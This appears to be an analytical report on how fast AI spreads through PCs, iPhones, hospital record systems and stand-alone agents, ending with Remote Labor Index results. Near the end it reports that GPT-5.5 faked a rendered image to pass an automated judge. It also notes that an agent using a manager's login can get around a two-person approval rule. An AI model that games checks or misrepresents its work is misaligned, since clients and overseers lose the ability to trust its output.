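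Workers do not always wait for approval to use a stand-alone product, either. Dillon and colleagues note that generative AI needs no new equipment, so people can use it at work without their employer's support. They also note that surveys of workers find more use than surveys of firms do. Someone who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot bypasses procurement, often against company policy.

Office suite vendors should have a larger head start with agents than they had with chatbots. A worker can use a chatbot in a browser tab, but an agent that reads the inbox, changes the shared budget and replies to suppliers needs access that usually only the IT department can grant.

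## Personal computers and phones

An agent in an office suite runs in the vendor's data centre, and the worker's laptop does little more than display the results. But computer and phone makers also sell new devices by promoting AI functions that older ones can't run. Whether device replacement slows the spread of agents depends on how much of an agent's work has to happen on the device.

### The end of Windows 10

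Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025. Owners could move to Windows 11 free if their computer met its requirements, but many older machines don't. Otherwise they could buy a new PC, sign up for extended security updates, or keep using Windows 10 without fixes. *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* (Bissett, 2026) reports that Microsoft issued 966 fixes on one day in September 2026, and that a Windows 10 machine received all the ones that applied to it if its owner had signed up for extended updates, and none otherwise.

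Microsoft first offered consumers one extra year of Windows 10 updates, to October 2026. On 25 June 2026 it added a second year, to 12 October 2027, in an editor's note on an old blog post. The second year is free, and James (2026), in *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year*, noted that it came as a memory shortage was pushing up PC prices. Firms pay for their updates, and the price rises every year. According to Hale (2026), in *Users are finally switching over to Windows 11*, that was the main reason users were finally switching to Windows 11 in October. Microsoft set a deadline and then softened it, as SAP did with its old software.

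The web analytics firm StatCounter estimates what share of Windows computers run each version. heise online's *Windows 10*, Novyny.LIVE's *Windows 10 is falling behind* and Windows Report's *Windows 11 Market Share Explodes to 72.78% in February 2026* reported these figures:

| Month | Windows 11 | Windows 10 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 34.9% | 61.8% |
| October 2025 | over 55% | 41.7% |
| February 2026 | 72.8% | 26.3% |

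StatCounter's estimate of Windows 10's share of Windows computers fell 9.5 percentage points in February 2026. Even if there were only a billion Windows computers, that would be 95 million machines in a month, and manufacturers shipped 65.6 million PCs of every kind in the whole first quarter. New computers can't explain a drop that large. Some of it must have come from free upgrades on existing machines, and some was probably measurement error. TweakTown's *Windows 11 market share slips, users retreat back to Windows 10* calls StatCounter's numbers an approximation and notes that only Microsoft knows the real ones.

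*Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) reports that 16.9% of Windows PCs still ran Windows 10 by July and that migration was slowing. That figure may not be comparable with StatCounter's, but one in six is plausible nine months after a deadline that owners could postpone. The free upgrade is a retrofit that changes the software but not the chips, so it doesn't help with functions that need new chips.

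### AI PCs and Copilot+

An AI PC is a computer with a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip that does the arithmetic for AI models. An ordinary processor or graphics chip can do the same arithmetic, but less efficiently, which slows the computer and drains its battery. I-Connect007's *IDC Forecasts Artificial Intelligence PCs to Account for Nearly 60%* attributes this explanation to IDC, a market research firm that tracks device shipments. IDC puts NPUs that perform fewer than 40 trillion operations a second in its lowest class. Microsoft labels PCs above that threshold Copilot+, and some Windows 11 features work only on them.

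Even a fast NPU can run only a fairly small model, because the model has to fit in the computer's memory. A model with 3 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, takes up 1.5 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in half a byte. A model with a trillion parameters would need 500 gigabytes, many times the memory of an ordinary laptop. The most capable agents therefore run in data centres, whatever chip the user has bought.

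The available figures for AI PCs' share of 2026 sales are forecasts from 2025. Gartner (2025) predicted 77.8 million AI PCs in 2025, or 31% of the market, and a 55% share in 2026. Counterpoint Research also forecast more than half in *AI Advanced PCs to Surpass Half of Global Shipments in 2026*. Gartner's later shipment figures allow a partial check of its 2025 forecast. Lenovo shipped 73.6 million PCs in 2025, or 27.2% of the market, which implies a total of about 270 million, compared with the roughly 250 million implied by the forecast. If the number of AI PCs matched the forecast, their share was about 29%.

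AI PCs' share of sales is a fitment rate, so it is well above their share of PCs in use. If both of Gartner's forecasts are right, manufacturers ship 260 million PCs in 2026, and 1.5 billion are in use, then AI PCs from the two forecast years would make up about 15% of that total. Fewer would qualify as Copilot+ PCs, because Gartner's category is broader.

*Don't fall behind* (Mainelli, 2026) reports much more optimistic results from an IDC survey sponsored by the chipmaker Qualcomm. In the survey, 75% of American organisations expected to have deployed Copilot+ PCs by the end of 2026, and more than half expected them to make up at least half of their fleet. A firm that replaces a quarter of its PCs each year could reach half only if nearly every machine it bought in 2025 and 2026 was a Copilot+ PC. Worldwide, less than a third of the PCs sold in 2025 had any NPU. American firms may be ahead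 of the rest of the world, but the answers seem to reflect intentions more than actual purchases.

### Did buyers want the AI?

Firms that bought AI PCs in 2024 and 2025 mostly did so because they needed new computers. Blanchard (2025), in *Don't Expect an Acceleration in the Rate of AI PC Adoption*, attributes the purchases mainly to the end of support for Windows 10, and only secondarily to what the machines could do. Rishi Padhi of Gartner, quoted in Infinity Compliance's *AI PCs primarily for future-proofing, not immediate business value*, said that most AI functions on PCs had yet to raise productivity much compared with AI in the cloud, and that many firms were buying to prepare for the future. According to TBR's *Supply Chain Threatens the Rise of AI PC in 2026*, chipmakers' rebates and cheaper configurations also narrowed the price gap between AI PCs and other PCs, so some firms got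 an NPU in the course of a routine replacement.

These are analysts' judgements, and consultancies that sell advice to the industry have their own interests, though their conclusion is less flattering to PC makers than one might expect. Gartner was less dismissive in April, when its *Market Share Alert* (2026) listed the upgrade to AI PCs as one reason for business demand in the first quarter, alongside delayed moves to Windows 11. The two reasons are hard to separate, since a firm that needs new laptops will probably choose ones with an NPU if they cost little extra, whether or not anyone there uses the NPU.

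### Memory prices

PC shipments grew 2.5% year over year in the first quarter of 2026, then fell 3.8% in the second and 20.1% in the third, to 62.7 million, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Vendors and shops had stocked up early in the year to get ahead of price rises, and then had more computers than they could sell at high prices in a weakening economy. Bouchard and Ngatia (2026), in *PC Market Enters Volatile Year with Confidence*, had already attributed part of the first quarter's growth to expected price rises.

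The one-fifth fall in shipments exaggerates the effect on replacement. IDC's figures imply shipments of about 197 million PCs in the first three quarters, about 8% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Shipments also measure deliveries to shops rather than computers put into use, so actual replacement probably varied less from quarter to quarter.

High prices are likely to keep slowing replacement. IDC forecast that the average PC would cost 17% more in 2026, and experts expect the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027, according to Windows Central's *PC shipments plunged in early 2026*. Ubrani and Bouchard (2026) warned in January that consumers might put off purchases or spend their money on something else. IDC blames the high prices on the building of data centres for AI. This building makes cloud agents available on any computer, but it also raises the price of computers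 that can run AI locally.

### Phones

iPhones show the gap between software and hardware more clearly than PCs do, because Apple controls both. Apple released iOS 27, the latest version of its phone software, on 14 September 2026. By early December it was on 60.7% of iPhones, according to Vaculík (2026), in *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci*. Its predecessor, iOS 26, was on 79% of all iPhones by June, nine months after release, and on 86% of those introduced in the last four years, as MacRumors' *Apple Reveals How Many iPhones Were Running iOS 26 Before WWDC* (2026) reported from Apple's figures. No product in the earlier sections that needed new hardware has spread at anything like that speed.

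iOS 27 runs on the iPhone 11 and later, a range that goes back to 2019. Its AI functions, which Apple sells under the name Apple Intelligence, need a newer phone. Apple limits them to the iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, the iPhone 16 models and everything since. They include Siri AI, a new version of Apple's voice assistant that can draw on the user's own data and work with apps. Owners also need several gigabytes of free storage and matching language settings. Apple Intelligence doesn't work on phones bought in mainland China while Apple deals with regulators there, so for those owners a certification tie holds things up, even on this year's model.

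Some functions need an even newer phone. Lovejoy (2026), in *Base model iPhone 18 very likely to support all Siri AI features*, reported in June that only three existing models could run every on-device Siri AI feature, because the full set needs at least 12 gigabytes of memory. An iPhone 16 bought in 2025 supports Apple Intelligence but cannot run all of these features.

*Aging iPhones may slow Apple's AI push* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley estimated in June that 850 million iPhones in use could not run Apple Intelligence and 1.3 billion could not run the full version of Siri. Counterpoint Research's *Apple Has Shipped Over 450 million Apple Intelligence-Capable iPhones* (2026) counted over 450 million eligible phones shipped up to March. With 450 million eligible phones and 850 million ineligible ones, the eligible share is about 35%.

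That estimate is rough. Some of the 450 million have since broken, and Morgan Stanley's second figure implies that there are more than 1.3 billion iPhones. TelemetryDeck's *iPhone Models Market Share in 2025* (2025), which uses data from apps, suggests a higher share. Four eligible Pro models alone made up close to 40% of the iPhones in its data for September 2025. But people who use many apps probably have newer phones than average, and the most common model was the iPhone 13, which isn't eligible.

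### How many iPhones will qualify in three years

If Apple sells 240 million iPhones a year, about its recent pace, and 1.3 billion stay in use, the turnover rate is 18.5% a year, more than three times that of American cars. The average iPhone then stays in use for about five and a half years. Owners can replace their phones much sooner than that, since many phones pass to a relative or a second-hand buyer.

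The turnover formula gives a range for mid-2029, depending on which phones drop out of use. The second row assumes that 5% of iPhones can run all of Siri AI's on-device functions today and that 60% of new ones will be able to.

| What the phone must run | Mid-2026 | Mid-2029, phones leave at random | Mid-2029, oldest leave first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Intelligence (every new iPhone qualifies) | 35% | 65% | 90% |
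| All of Siri AI's on-device functions (60% qualify) | 5% | 30% | 38% |

In the first row, the ineligible share falls from 65% to 35% under random scrapping, shrinking by 18.5% of its value each year. If the oldest phones go first, the 720 million new iPhones replace 720 million of the 850 million ineligible ones. The actual share should lie between these two cases, because people drop and lose new phones as well as retiring old ones. Starting from 1.4 billion iPhones hardly changes the result.

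The second row depends far more on Apple's choices than on its customers' choices. If every new iPhone had enough memory from now on, as Lovejoy thought likely for the basic iPhone 18, the range would be 49 to 60%. If Apple raised the requirement again, all the figures would fall because some phones that now qualify would no longer do so, as happened to cars with Tesla's Hardware 3.

Sales could also change. Erik Woodring of Morgan Stanley argues that the new Siri will set off a wave of upgrades, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s AI could usher in a historic upgrade cycle* (2026). Recent sales give this little support so far. Counterpoint Research noted that the iPhone 17 had outsold its predecessor and brought Apple record first-quarter iPhone revenue without the new Siri, and concluded that AI was not a main reason to buy. That doesn't show how people will respond now that Siri AI has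 arrived. In the other direction, MacDailyNews' *Nearly 1 in 4 active smartphones is an Apple iPhone* (2026) warned in February of upgrades delayed by the memory shortage. A drop to 200 million iPhones a year would cut the random-scrapping figure for 2029 from 65% to about 60%.

None of this measures use. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, said in January 2026 that most people with supported iPhones were using Apple Intelligence, but gave no numbers (Vikhyat, *Apple Intelligence Sees Strong Early Adoption, Says Tim Cook*). His claim could include people who had used a feature only once, such as by reading a notification summary.

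Samsung and Google have been more willing to send AI to phones they had already sold. Samsung introduced its Galaxy AI features with the Galaxy S24 in January 2024 and began adding most of them to the previous year's models by software update about two months later. Google at first kept Gemini Nano, its model for phones, off the Pixel 8 because of hardware limits, then offered it there as an option for developers. Such limits depend partly on the vendor's judgement of how much slowness customers will tolerate. Vendors can revise that judgement in a few weeks, but only for phones that were already nearly good enough.

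### What has to run on the device

Users and vendors both have good reasons to run a model locally. A lawyer may not want to send a client's papers to anyone else's servers. Live translation of a phone call becomes awkward if every sentence has to travel to a data centre and back, and a phone on a plane may have no connection at all. Vendors benefit because the customer's chip and battery do work that the vendor would otherwise pay for.

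Speed, offline use and privacy are weaker reasons to run AI on the device for agents than for small, quick functions. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to compare insurance quotes and fill in a form, and the connection delays each step by a fifth of a second. That adds ten seconds to a job that might take several minutes. The agent needs the internet anyway, since the quotes and the form are online. Privacy is a stronger reason, though less so for a firm whose office suite already keeps its documents on the vendor's servers.

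Apple's Siri AI, photo-editing tools and Image Playground image generator all rely partly on models in data centres. Apple sets daily limits on their use and plans to charge for more. A five-year-old iPhone could in principle send the same requests to the same servers, and its owner can use ChatGPT. Apple may have good reasons to exclude the older phone from Siri AI, since the phone has to find the relevant personal data and probably does part of that work itself. Still, Siri AI requires a new iPhone partly because Apple chose to require one, and not only because of the old phone's limits.

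A ten-year-old laptop that still gets security fixes can run a cloud agent in a browser. The agent reads web pages, writes code and works on uploaded files in the data centre, while the laptop sends instructions and displays results. Working with programs and files on the laptop itself is harder, because the agent usually needs an installed app, which may not support an old version of Windows. The laptop therefore needs an operating system that still gets security fixes, but this requirement is far lower than that for a Copilot+ PC, and Microsoft's extra year of updates allowed many older machines to keep meeting it.

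The strong form of the replacement hypothesis fails for agents that can be reached through a browser. A forecaster who assumed in advance that these agents would need an AI PC would have limited them to perhaps 15% of computers in 2026, when nearly every computer with a current browser could reach one. The weak form holds for functions that have to run on the device. For those, the turnover formula gives a usable range if the forecaster also predicts which devices the vendor will make eligible.

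Local agents could make PC replacement matter more later. Blanchard expects a second surge of PC upgrades around 2028, though the date is a consultancy's guess. These upgrades would be to machines that can run agents securely without the cloud, with NPUs that perform more than 60 trillion operations a second. If that requirement is right, many of the Copilot+ PCs that firms are buying now would not meet it, and a forecast of local agents should not count them as eligible.

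## AI inside hospital record systems

The American Hospital Association surveys hospitals about their computer systems every year and now asks who developed the AI they use. The answers are direct evidence of whether organisations get AI from the supplier of a system they already run. In hospitals that system is the electronic health record (EHR), which holds each patient's diagnoses, test results, prescriptions and notes. Staff also use it to order tests and send bills. A program that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, needs the latest temperature and blood results, so it has to be part of the EHR or connect to it.

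### How the government paid for electronic records

American hospitals bought most of their electronic health record (EHR) systems within a few years because the government paid them to. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 offered money to acute care hospitals, which treat short-term illness and injury. An often-quoted estimate from about that time is that 9% of hospitals had even a "basic" EHR, though the figure depends on a very specific definition of "basic".

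Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha measured the effect of the payments by comparing 4,268 hospitals that could get them with 851 that could not. The table combines the results from Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption* and the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

| Hospitals | Yearly rise in EHR adoption, 2008–10 | Yearly rise, 2011–15 | Change |
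|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible for payments | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | +11.0 |
| Not eligible | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | +3.2 |

Adoption also sped up among ineligible hospitals, so eligible hospitals would probably have bought EHRs somewhat faster even without the payments. Subtracting the ineligible hospitals' 3.2-point increase from the eligible hospitals' 11.0 leaves 7.8 points a year as the effect of the payments. Over five years that is 39% of eligible hospitals, or nearly 1,700. The programme paid acute care hospitals $21 billion, or about $12.6 million for each additional hospital that adopted an EHR. That figure is high partly because it includes payments to hospitals that would have bought an EHR anyway.

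The 7.8 points may be too high. The ineligible hospitals included psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals, and software companies may have had less to offer them. If so, those hospitals' slow growth is a poor guide to what general hospitals would have done without payments.

HITECH gave every eligible hospital without an EHR a reason to buy one right away. It therefore worked much faster than a rule about new cars, which affects only the cars that people are buying anyway and so spreads only as fast as the fleet turns over.

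### Why hospitals rarely change supplier

A hospital that changes suppliers has to repeat most of the work of the first installation. Registration, charting, orders, billing and patient messages share one database, so it is difficult to replace just one part. The hospital also has to move years of patient records and retrain its doctors and nurses while they go on treating patients. *Switching Costs Entrench Epic Incumbency*, by the investor research firm Sacra, puts the cost of a large implementation at $650 million or more and says that relationships with a supplier often last over ten years. A small hospital would pay far less.

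Market shares also move slowly. Epic, the largest supplier, had 42% of the acute care market in the 2025 data that MedCity News (2026) cites, and Oracle Health was second with 23%. By August 2026 Epic had 43.7%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). These are net figures, so they leave out switches between suppliers that offset each other.

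Suppliers add AI to the record systems that hospitals already run, so a hospital's access to it depends on which supplier it chose, perhaps ten years ago. If hospitals could get AI only by changing supplier, it would spread more slowly than lane centering in cars.

### Who supplies the predictive models

A predictive model estimates the chance of an event such as sepsis, a fall or a return to hospital within a month. In the January 2025 issue of *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the association's 2023 survey and found that 1,696 hospitals, or about 65%, used AI or predictive models integrated with their EHR, as MedTech Dive reports. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from their EHR developer.

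Among the hospitals using these models, 61% had tested their accuracy on data from their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. So about 40% of all hospitals were using models they had tested for accuracy, and another 25% were using models they hadn't. A model that predicts readmissions well in a city hospital may do badly in a rural one, where patients are older or live far from a clinic. A hospital that gets its model from the EHR supplier is spared the work of connecting it, but still has to test how well it works there.

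*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a later US health department brief on the same survey, reports that 66% of hospitals used predictive AI within the EHR in 2023 and 71% in 2024. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, 90% of hospitals with the leading EHR used predictive models in 2024, compared with 50% of other hospitals. The same article reports use at 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger group and 37% of independent ones.

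These gaps overlap, because a hospital with the leading EHR is also more likely to be large and part of a group. The newest study, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), separates them by adjusting for size, ownership, group membership, finances and other characteristics. Among the 2,203 hospitals that responded between April and October 2025, those with Epic were still 21 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI, and those in a group were 24 points more likely. The EHR therefore seems to matter a good deal in its own right, though Epic's customers may also differ in ways the survey doesn't record, such as the skill of their IT staff.

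In 2025, 69% of hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 71% a year earlier. The apparent drop is probably due to the questionnaire, which asked for the first time about AI outside the electronic health record (EHR) as well as inside it. Only 57% reported predictive AI inside the EHR, and hospitals are unlikely to have removed that many models in a year.

The survey probably overstates the national figures slightly. After weighting, 53% of the surveyed hospitals used Epic, well above Epic's market share, although the two percentages may count hospitals differently. If hospitals with Epic were more likely to respond, correcting for that would lower the share of hospitals using AI by a few percentage points at most.

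Hospitals could name more than one source for their AI. Among those using each type, the shares were:

| Type of AI | EHR developer | Third party | The hospital itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| Generative (produces new text) | 61% | 85% | 29% |

Where hospitals get an AI tool depends on where the data it uses are kept. Of the hospitals using AI to draft messages to patients, 77% got it only from their electronic health record (EHR) developer, whose software already carries the messages. Of those using AI to help read medical images, 73% got it only from other sources. Hospitals usually keep scans in a separate system, so the EHR developer has less of an advantage there.

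### AI that writes the notes

Doctors write a note about every visit, often in the evening. An AI scribe drafts the note from a recording of the conversation, which the doctor makes on a phone with the patient's consent. The draft follows the usual headings, and the doctor corrects and signs it. A scribe that only drafts notes is barely an agent, but newer versions also prepare orders for tests and medicines, which the doctor has to approve.

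Hospitals adopted generative AI in their electronic health records (EHRs) very quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) uses the 2024 survey, in which 32% of hospitals had it and another 25% planned to have it within a year. In 2025, 61% had it, slightly more than the plans implied. About 43% of the hospitals without it gained it in that single year. Epic's market share moved by under two points over the same period, so changes of EHR supplier can explain almost none of the growth.

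AI scribes were the most common use of AI in 2025, at 73% of hospitals. The survey ended four months before Epic released its own scribe, so nearly all the Epic hospitals that used scribes must have been using another company's product. HIT Consultant (2025) reported that Microsoft, whose product is now called Dragon Copilot, led the market at the end of 2025, followed by the start-up Abridge and then Oracle Health.

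A hospital counts towards the 73% if a single clinic uses a scribe, so the share of doctors using one was certainly lower. Vanderbilt University Medical Center, for example, would have counted as a user from March 2024, when it began a pilot with 10 doctors and other clinicians. The pilot had about 90 when it ended eight months later, and the hospital then offered the tool to all its outpatient and emergency clinicians at once, according to *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*.

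These scribes count as stand-alone adoption because hospitals bought them separately and kept their EHR, but they still depended on the EHR platform. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* describes how doctors at Stanford recorded their visits in Epic's phone app and Microsoft's software placed its draft in four sections of the Epic note. A company that Epic didn't work with would have found it harder to offer the same convenience.

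Stand-alone scribes can also work with very old systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs is partway through replacing VistA, the record system it built decades ago. In September 2026 it gave the scribe company Abridge a place on a $776 million contract that covers both VistA and the newer system (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Wins Seat on $775.7M VA Enterprise Contract*). Veterans' hospitals still using VistA can therefore get a scribe before the new system arrives.

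### How much time the scribes save

Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors to use Microsoft's AI scribe, a rival scribe called Nabla, or neither. Doctors with Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group. Doctors with Microsoft's scribe spent 1.7% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a note takes five minutes, Nabla would save about half a minute per note, or ten minutes in a day with 20 patients. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the time saved on each note the AI drafted could be larger.

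*Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that both products improved doctors' scores on a survey of well-being at work by similar amounts. Microsoft's product also made their work feel less demanding.

Larger studies without random assignment found modest savings too. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes* summarises one of 3,442 doctors, in which time per note fell from 5.3 to 4.8 minutes among those who used a scribe and from 5.0 to 4.7 among those who didn't, so the scribe itself saved perhaps 12 seconds per note. More recently, researchers at five academic medical centres found that users spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* notes that the gains were larger for doctors who used the scribe in more than half their visits. Doctors who choose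 to use a scribe that often may be the ones it suits best, so requiring others to do the same might save them less time.

Randomised evidence is scarce. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, includes 27 sources, and only two of them are randomised trials.

Few forecasters would have predicted from such small time savings that 73% of hospitals would adopt scribes by 2025. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, attributes adoption mainly to demand from clinicians who wanted relief from paperwork. Scribes also carry little risk because a doctor reads each note before signing it.

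### What happened when Epic built its own

Epic at first connected its customers to AI scribes from partners such as Microsoft and Abridge, according to KLAS Research (2025), a firm that interviews buyers of health software. Epic announced its own scribe in August 2025. Advisory Board (2025) reports that Microsoft supplied the transcription and Epic's software wrote the final note. Epic released the scribe in February 2026.

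TechTarget reported that seven organisations were using Epic's AI scribe at launch. By August more than 60 were using it, according to a Healthcare IT News report cited by MarketScale. Epic's summaries of patient records, another AI feature, were in use at more than 300 organisations by then. If the scribe keeps adding about nine organisations a month, it will reach 300 in late 2028. Growth could well be faster, because hospitals that already pay for another scribe have to wait for a convenient moment to switch. Some IT leaders said that contracts with their present supplier prevented them from changing soon, according to DistilINFO, so scribes at those hospitals have their own replacement cycle.

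Scribes from EHR suppliers have hurt some stand-alone companies more than others. Elizabeth Pew of KLAS Research reported in 2026 that these scribes were putting pressure on the other companies over cost and integration, and that Nabla and Heidi had suffered most. Nabla had saved more time than Microsoft in the Los Angeles trial, but that doesn't seem to have protected it. Abridge still led in hospitals' buying decisions, and the EHR suppliers' scribes performed worse than the rest of the market. Microsoft's performance had fallen sharply.

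A hospital that already has Epic's scribe will pay another supplier only for what that supplier does better, as with office suites. Stand-alone companies have responded by offering more than notes. Abridge has moved into insurance claims and nurses' work (Pennic, 2026, *Abridge Unveils AI-Native Clinician Intelligence Platform with Enterprise-Wide Northwestern Medicine Rollout*). In August, Abridge (2026) said that more than 300 health systems had adopted its AI for clinical decisions since April. Heidi raised $340 million in September to develop agents that work under supervision (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi Secures $340M to Transition from Clinical Documentation to Supervised Agentic Execution*). The funding reflects investors' expectations and is not evidence that Heidi has stopped losing hospitals to Epic.

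### Features that hospitals leave off

Epic said in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers used its AI. *Memorial Health holds off on 50 Epic AI features* (Diaz, 2026) reports that Memorial Health in Savannah, Georgia, has held off on 50 of Epic's AI features and plans to introduce them gradually, with clinicians overseeing the process. Memorial Health might still be part of the 85%, because an organisation can count as a user after switching on one feature, and Epic offers 120, according to Fierce Healthcare.

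Epic treats the last two stages separately. One of its programmes gives customers one score for how many relevant features they have configured and another for how thoroughly staff use them. A second programme pays grants to customers that meet its standards, for much the same reason that Detroit Edison lent motors to manufacturers. FMOL Health in Louisiana received $755,000, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *87 health systems named to Epic's 2026 Honor Roll, Gold Stars*.

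### The platform's part in the outcome

When AI depends on structured patient data, a hospital's EHR supplier largely decides which models the hospital gets and when. Richwine and colleagues found, after the same adjustments, that among hospitals using generative AI in 2025, those with Epic were 42 percentage points more likely than the others to get some of it from their EHR developer. But they were just as likely to use generative AI from a third party, so at that stage Epic's AI was adding to outside products rather than replacing them.

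Stand-alone products also seem to reach hospitals that the platforms serve less well. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but the gap for generative AI was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

Hospitals bought AI scribes from stand-alone companies for two or three years before Epic offered its own, so a forecast based on Epic's release date would have been years too late. A forecast based on those companies' early growth would now overstate how many hospitals will keep buying from them. Epic plans to make Agent Factory, its tool for building and running agents inside the EHR, widely available in 2027. Hospitals that want agents sooner can buy them elsewhere if the seller can access patient records.

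## Chatbots and coding agents, adopted without a new platform

Many AI products need less from the software around them than a start-up's AI scribe, which has to put its notes into the hospital's record system. People reach a chatbot through a web browser, a coding agent works on the code a firm already has, and a computer-use agent operates existing programs through the screen, keyboard and mouse. Under the strong form of the replacement hypothesis, none of these should have spread faster than people replace computers or business software, but chatbots did. Firms still have to give an agent access and data, and set up ways to check its work, before it can do much of theirs.

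### What each agent needs from a firm

A worker who wants help with a contract can paste the text into a chatbot, read the reply and copy the useful parts back. The worker chooses what to give the chatbot and checks what it produces, so the firm has no technical work to do. But the chatbot has little information about the firm beyond what the worker provides. If the answer depends on what a customer agreed to last year, somebody has to find that agreement first.

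A coding agent works in the folder that holds a program's source code. It reads and edits files, runs the program's tests and tries again if a test fails. It then submits the result as a proposed change, which a programmer can accept or reject. The agent needs permission to edit the code and a computer where it can run the program without doing damage. Before agents existed, most software teams already recorded every change, tested their programs and reviewed each other's work, so they can apply the same rules to the agent.

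A computer-use agent takes a screenshot, works out where to click or what to type, does it, and takes another screenshot to check the result. In principle it can work with any program that a person can operate, however old. The firm has to give it a user account, which can weaken the firm's safeguards. Many firms require one employee to enter a payment and another to approve it, and an agent that uses the login of a manager who can do both gets around that rule. Mistakes are also harder to reverse than in programming, since a firm that pays the wrong supplier has to ask for its money back.

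| Agent | Works through | What the firm has to arrange | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A browser or app | Rules on what staff may paste into it | The worker who asked |
| Coding agent | Code files and tests | Permission to edit the code and a safe place to run it | Automatic tests, then a programmer |
| Computer-use agent | The screens of existing programs | An account in each program, with limits | Someone who approves each action or inspects the records later |

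A trial is cheap compared with a new platform. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price for these models of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An agent that read 5 million tokens and wrote 200,000 while fixing a bug would cost $48. The manager of a software team can approve that without asking anyone and stop the next day if the result is poor.

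### The remote-worker argument

The best-known argument that agents will need little integration is *Situational Awareness* (2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner compared the models of the time to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes earlier. The models did not know the firm's documents and history, could work on a problem for only a few minutes, and could not use a computer as a person does. He expected developers to solve all three problems by about 2027.

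The result would be a "drop-in remote worker". A firm would give the agent accounts and background reading, as it would a new employee, and the agent would join calls, message colleagues and work independently for weeks to finish a project. The firm would need no new platform, because the agent would use its existing programs the way people do.

Aschenbrenner also argued that the value of AI to the economy would jump instead of rising smoothly. Firms have to do a lot of tedious work to get value from weaker models, such as changing procedures and connecting systems. A capable agent might arrive before they finished, and then they could skip the rest. A forecast drawn from firms' experience with weaker models would therefore be too low. Aschenbrenner allowed that robotics might take longer and that regulation or society's choices could slow adoption in medicine and law.

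The argument assumes that bringing in a remote employee takes little work, but many firms find it takes quite a lot. Somebody has to write down procedures that colleagues used to explain aloud, put documents where the newcomer can find them and decide what the newcomer may do without asking. UCLA Anderson Review's *Your Remote Job May Help AI Replace You* describes a working paper by Gregor Schubert, which found that firms that embraced remote work early are now adopting AI faster than others and relying less on new remote hires. This supports the comparison between agents and remote workers, and suggests that agents are easy to adopt where firms have already moved their business online. However, firms that took to remote work may simply be keener on new technology, which would produce the same pattern.

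### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index to measure how much paid remote work agents can do. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals over 6,000 hours and were worth more than $140,000. Each project averaged about 25 hours and $583. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the professional delivered. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good.

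The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By the middle of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same comparison.

The center's test setup supports Aschenbrenner's point about integration. The center took Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two coding agents that programmers use every day, and added one tool for controlling the screen. The agents then worked for up to 24 hours on a Linux desktop with more than 30 existing programs, such as Blender for 3D models and LibreOffice for documents, without needing versions that had AI built in.

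Checking the work was harder. The center built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%, so at least 65% of the work the judge accepted was not good enough. One project called for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 made a crude model and faked a picture with an image generator, which only someone who opened the model would notice.

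Suppose a firm gives every such project to an agent first, spends $150 on the agent (the center's limit per project for Fable 5) and $50 on a person to check the result, and pays a freelancer $583 whenever the result isn't good enough. At a success rate of 15.8%, the average project costs $691, so hiring the freelancer from the start would be cheaper. At 41.3%, it costs $542. The agent starts to save money at a success rate of about 34%, which the best model passed sometime between mid-2026 and November. The firm's equipment doesn't affect this calculation, but the cost of checking does. If checking cost $100, the agent would not save money even at 41.3%.

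The firm would save much more if it could predict which projects the agent would do well. The center found that agents succeeded no less often on projects that take people longer, so a project's length doesn't help with that prediction. Agents finished some coding work that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music that a skilled person writes down quickly. A manager has to learn an agent's strengths by trial, which is another cost that doesn't depend on the age of the firm's software.

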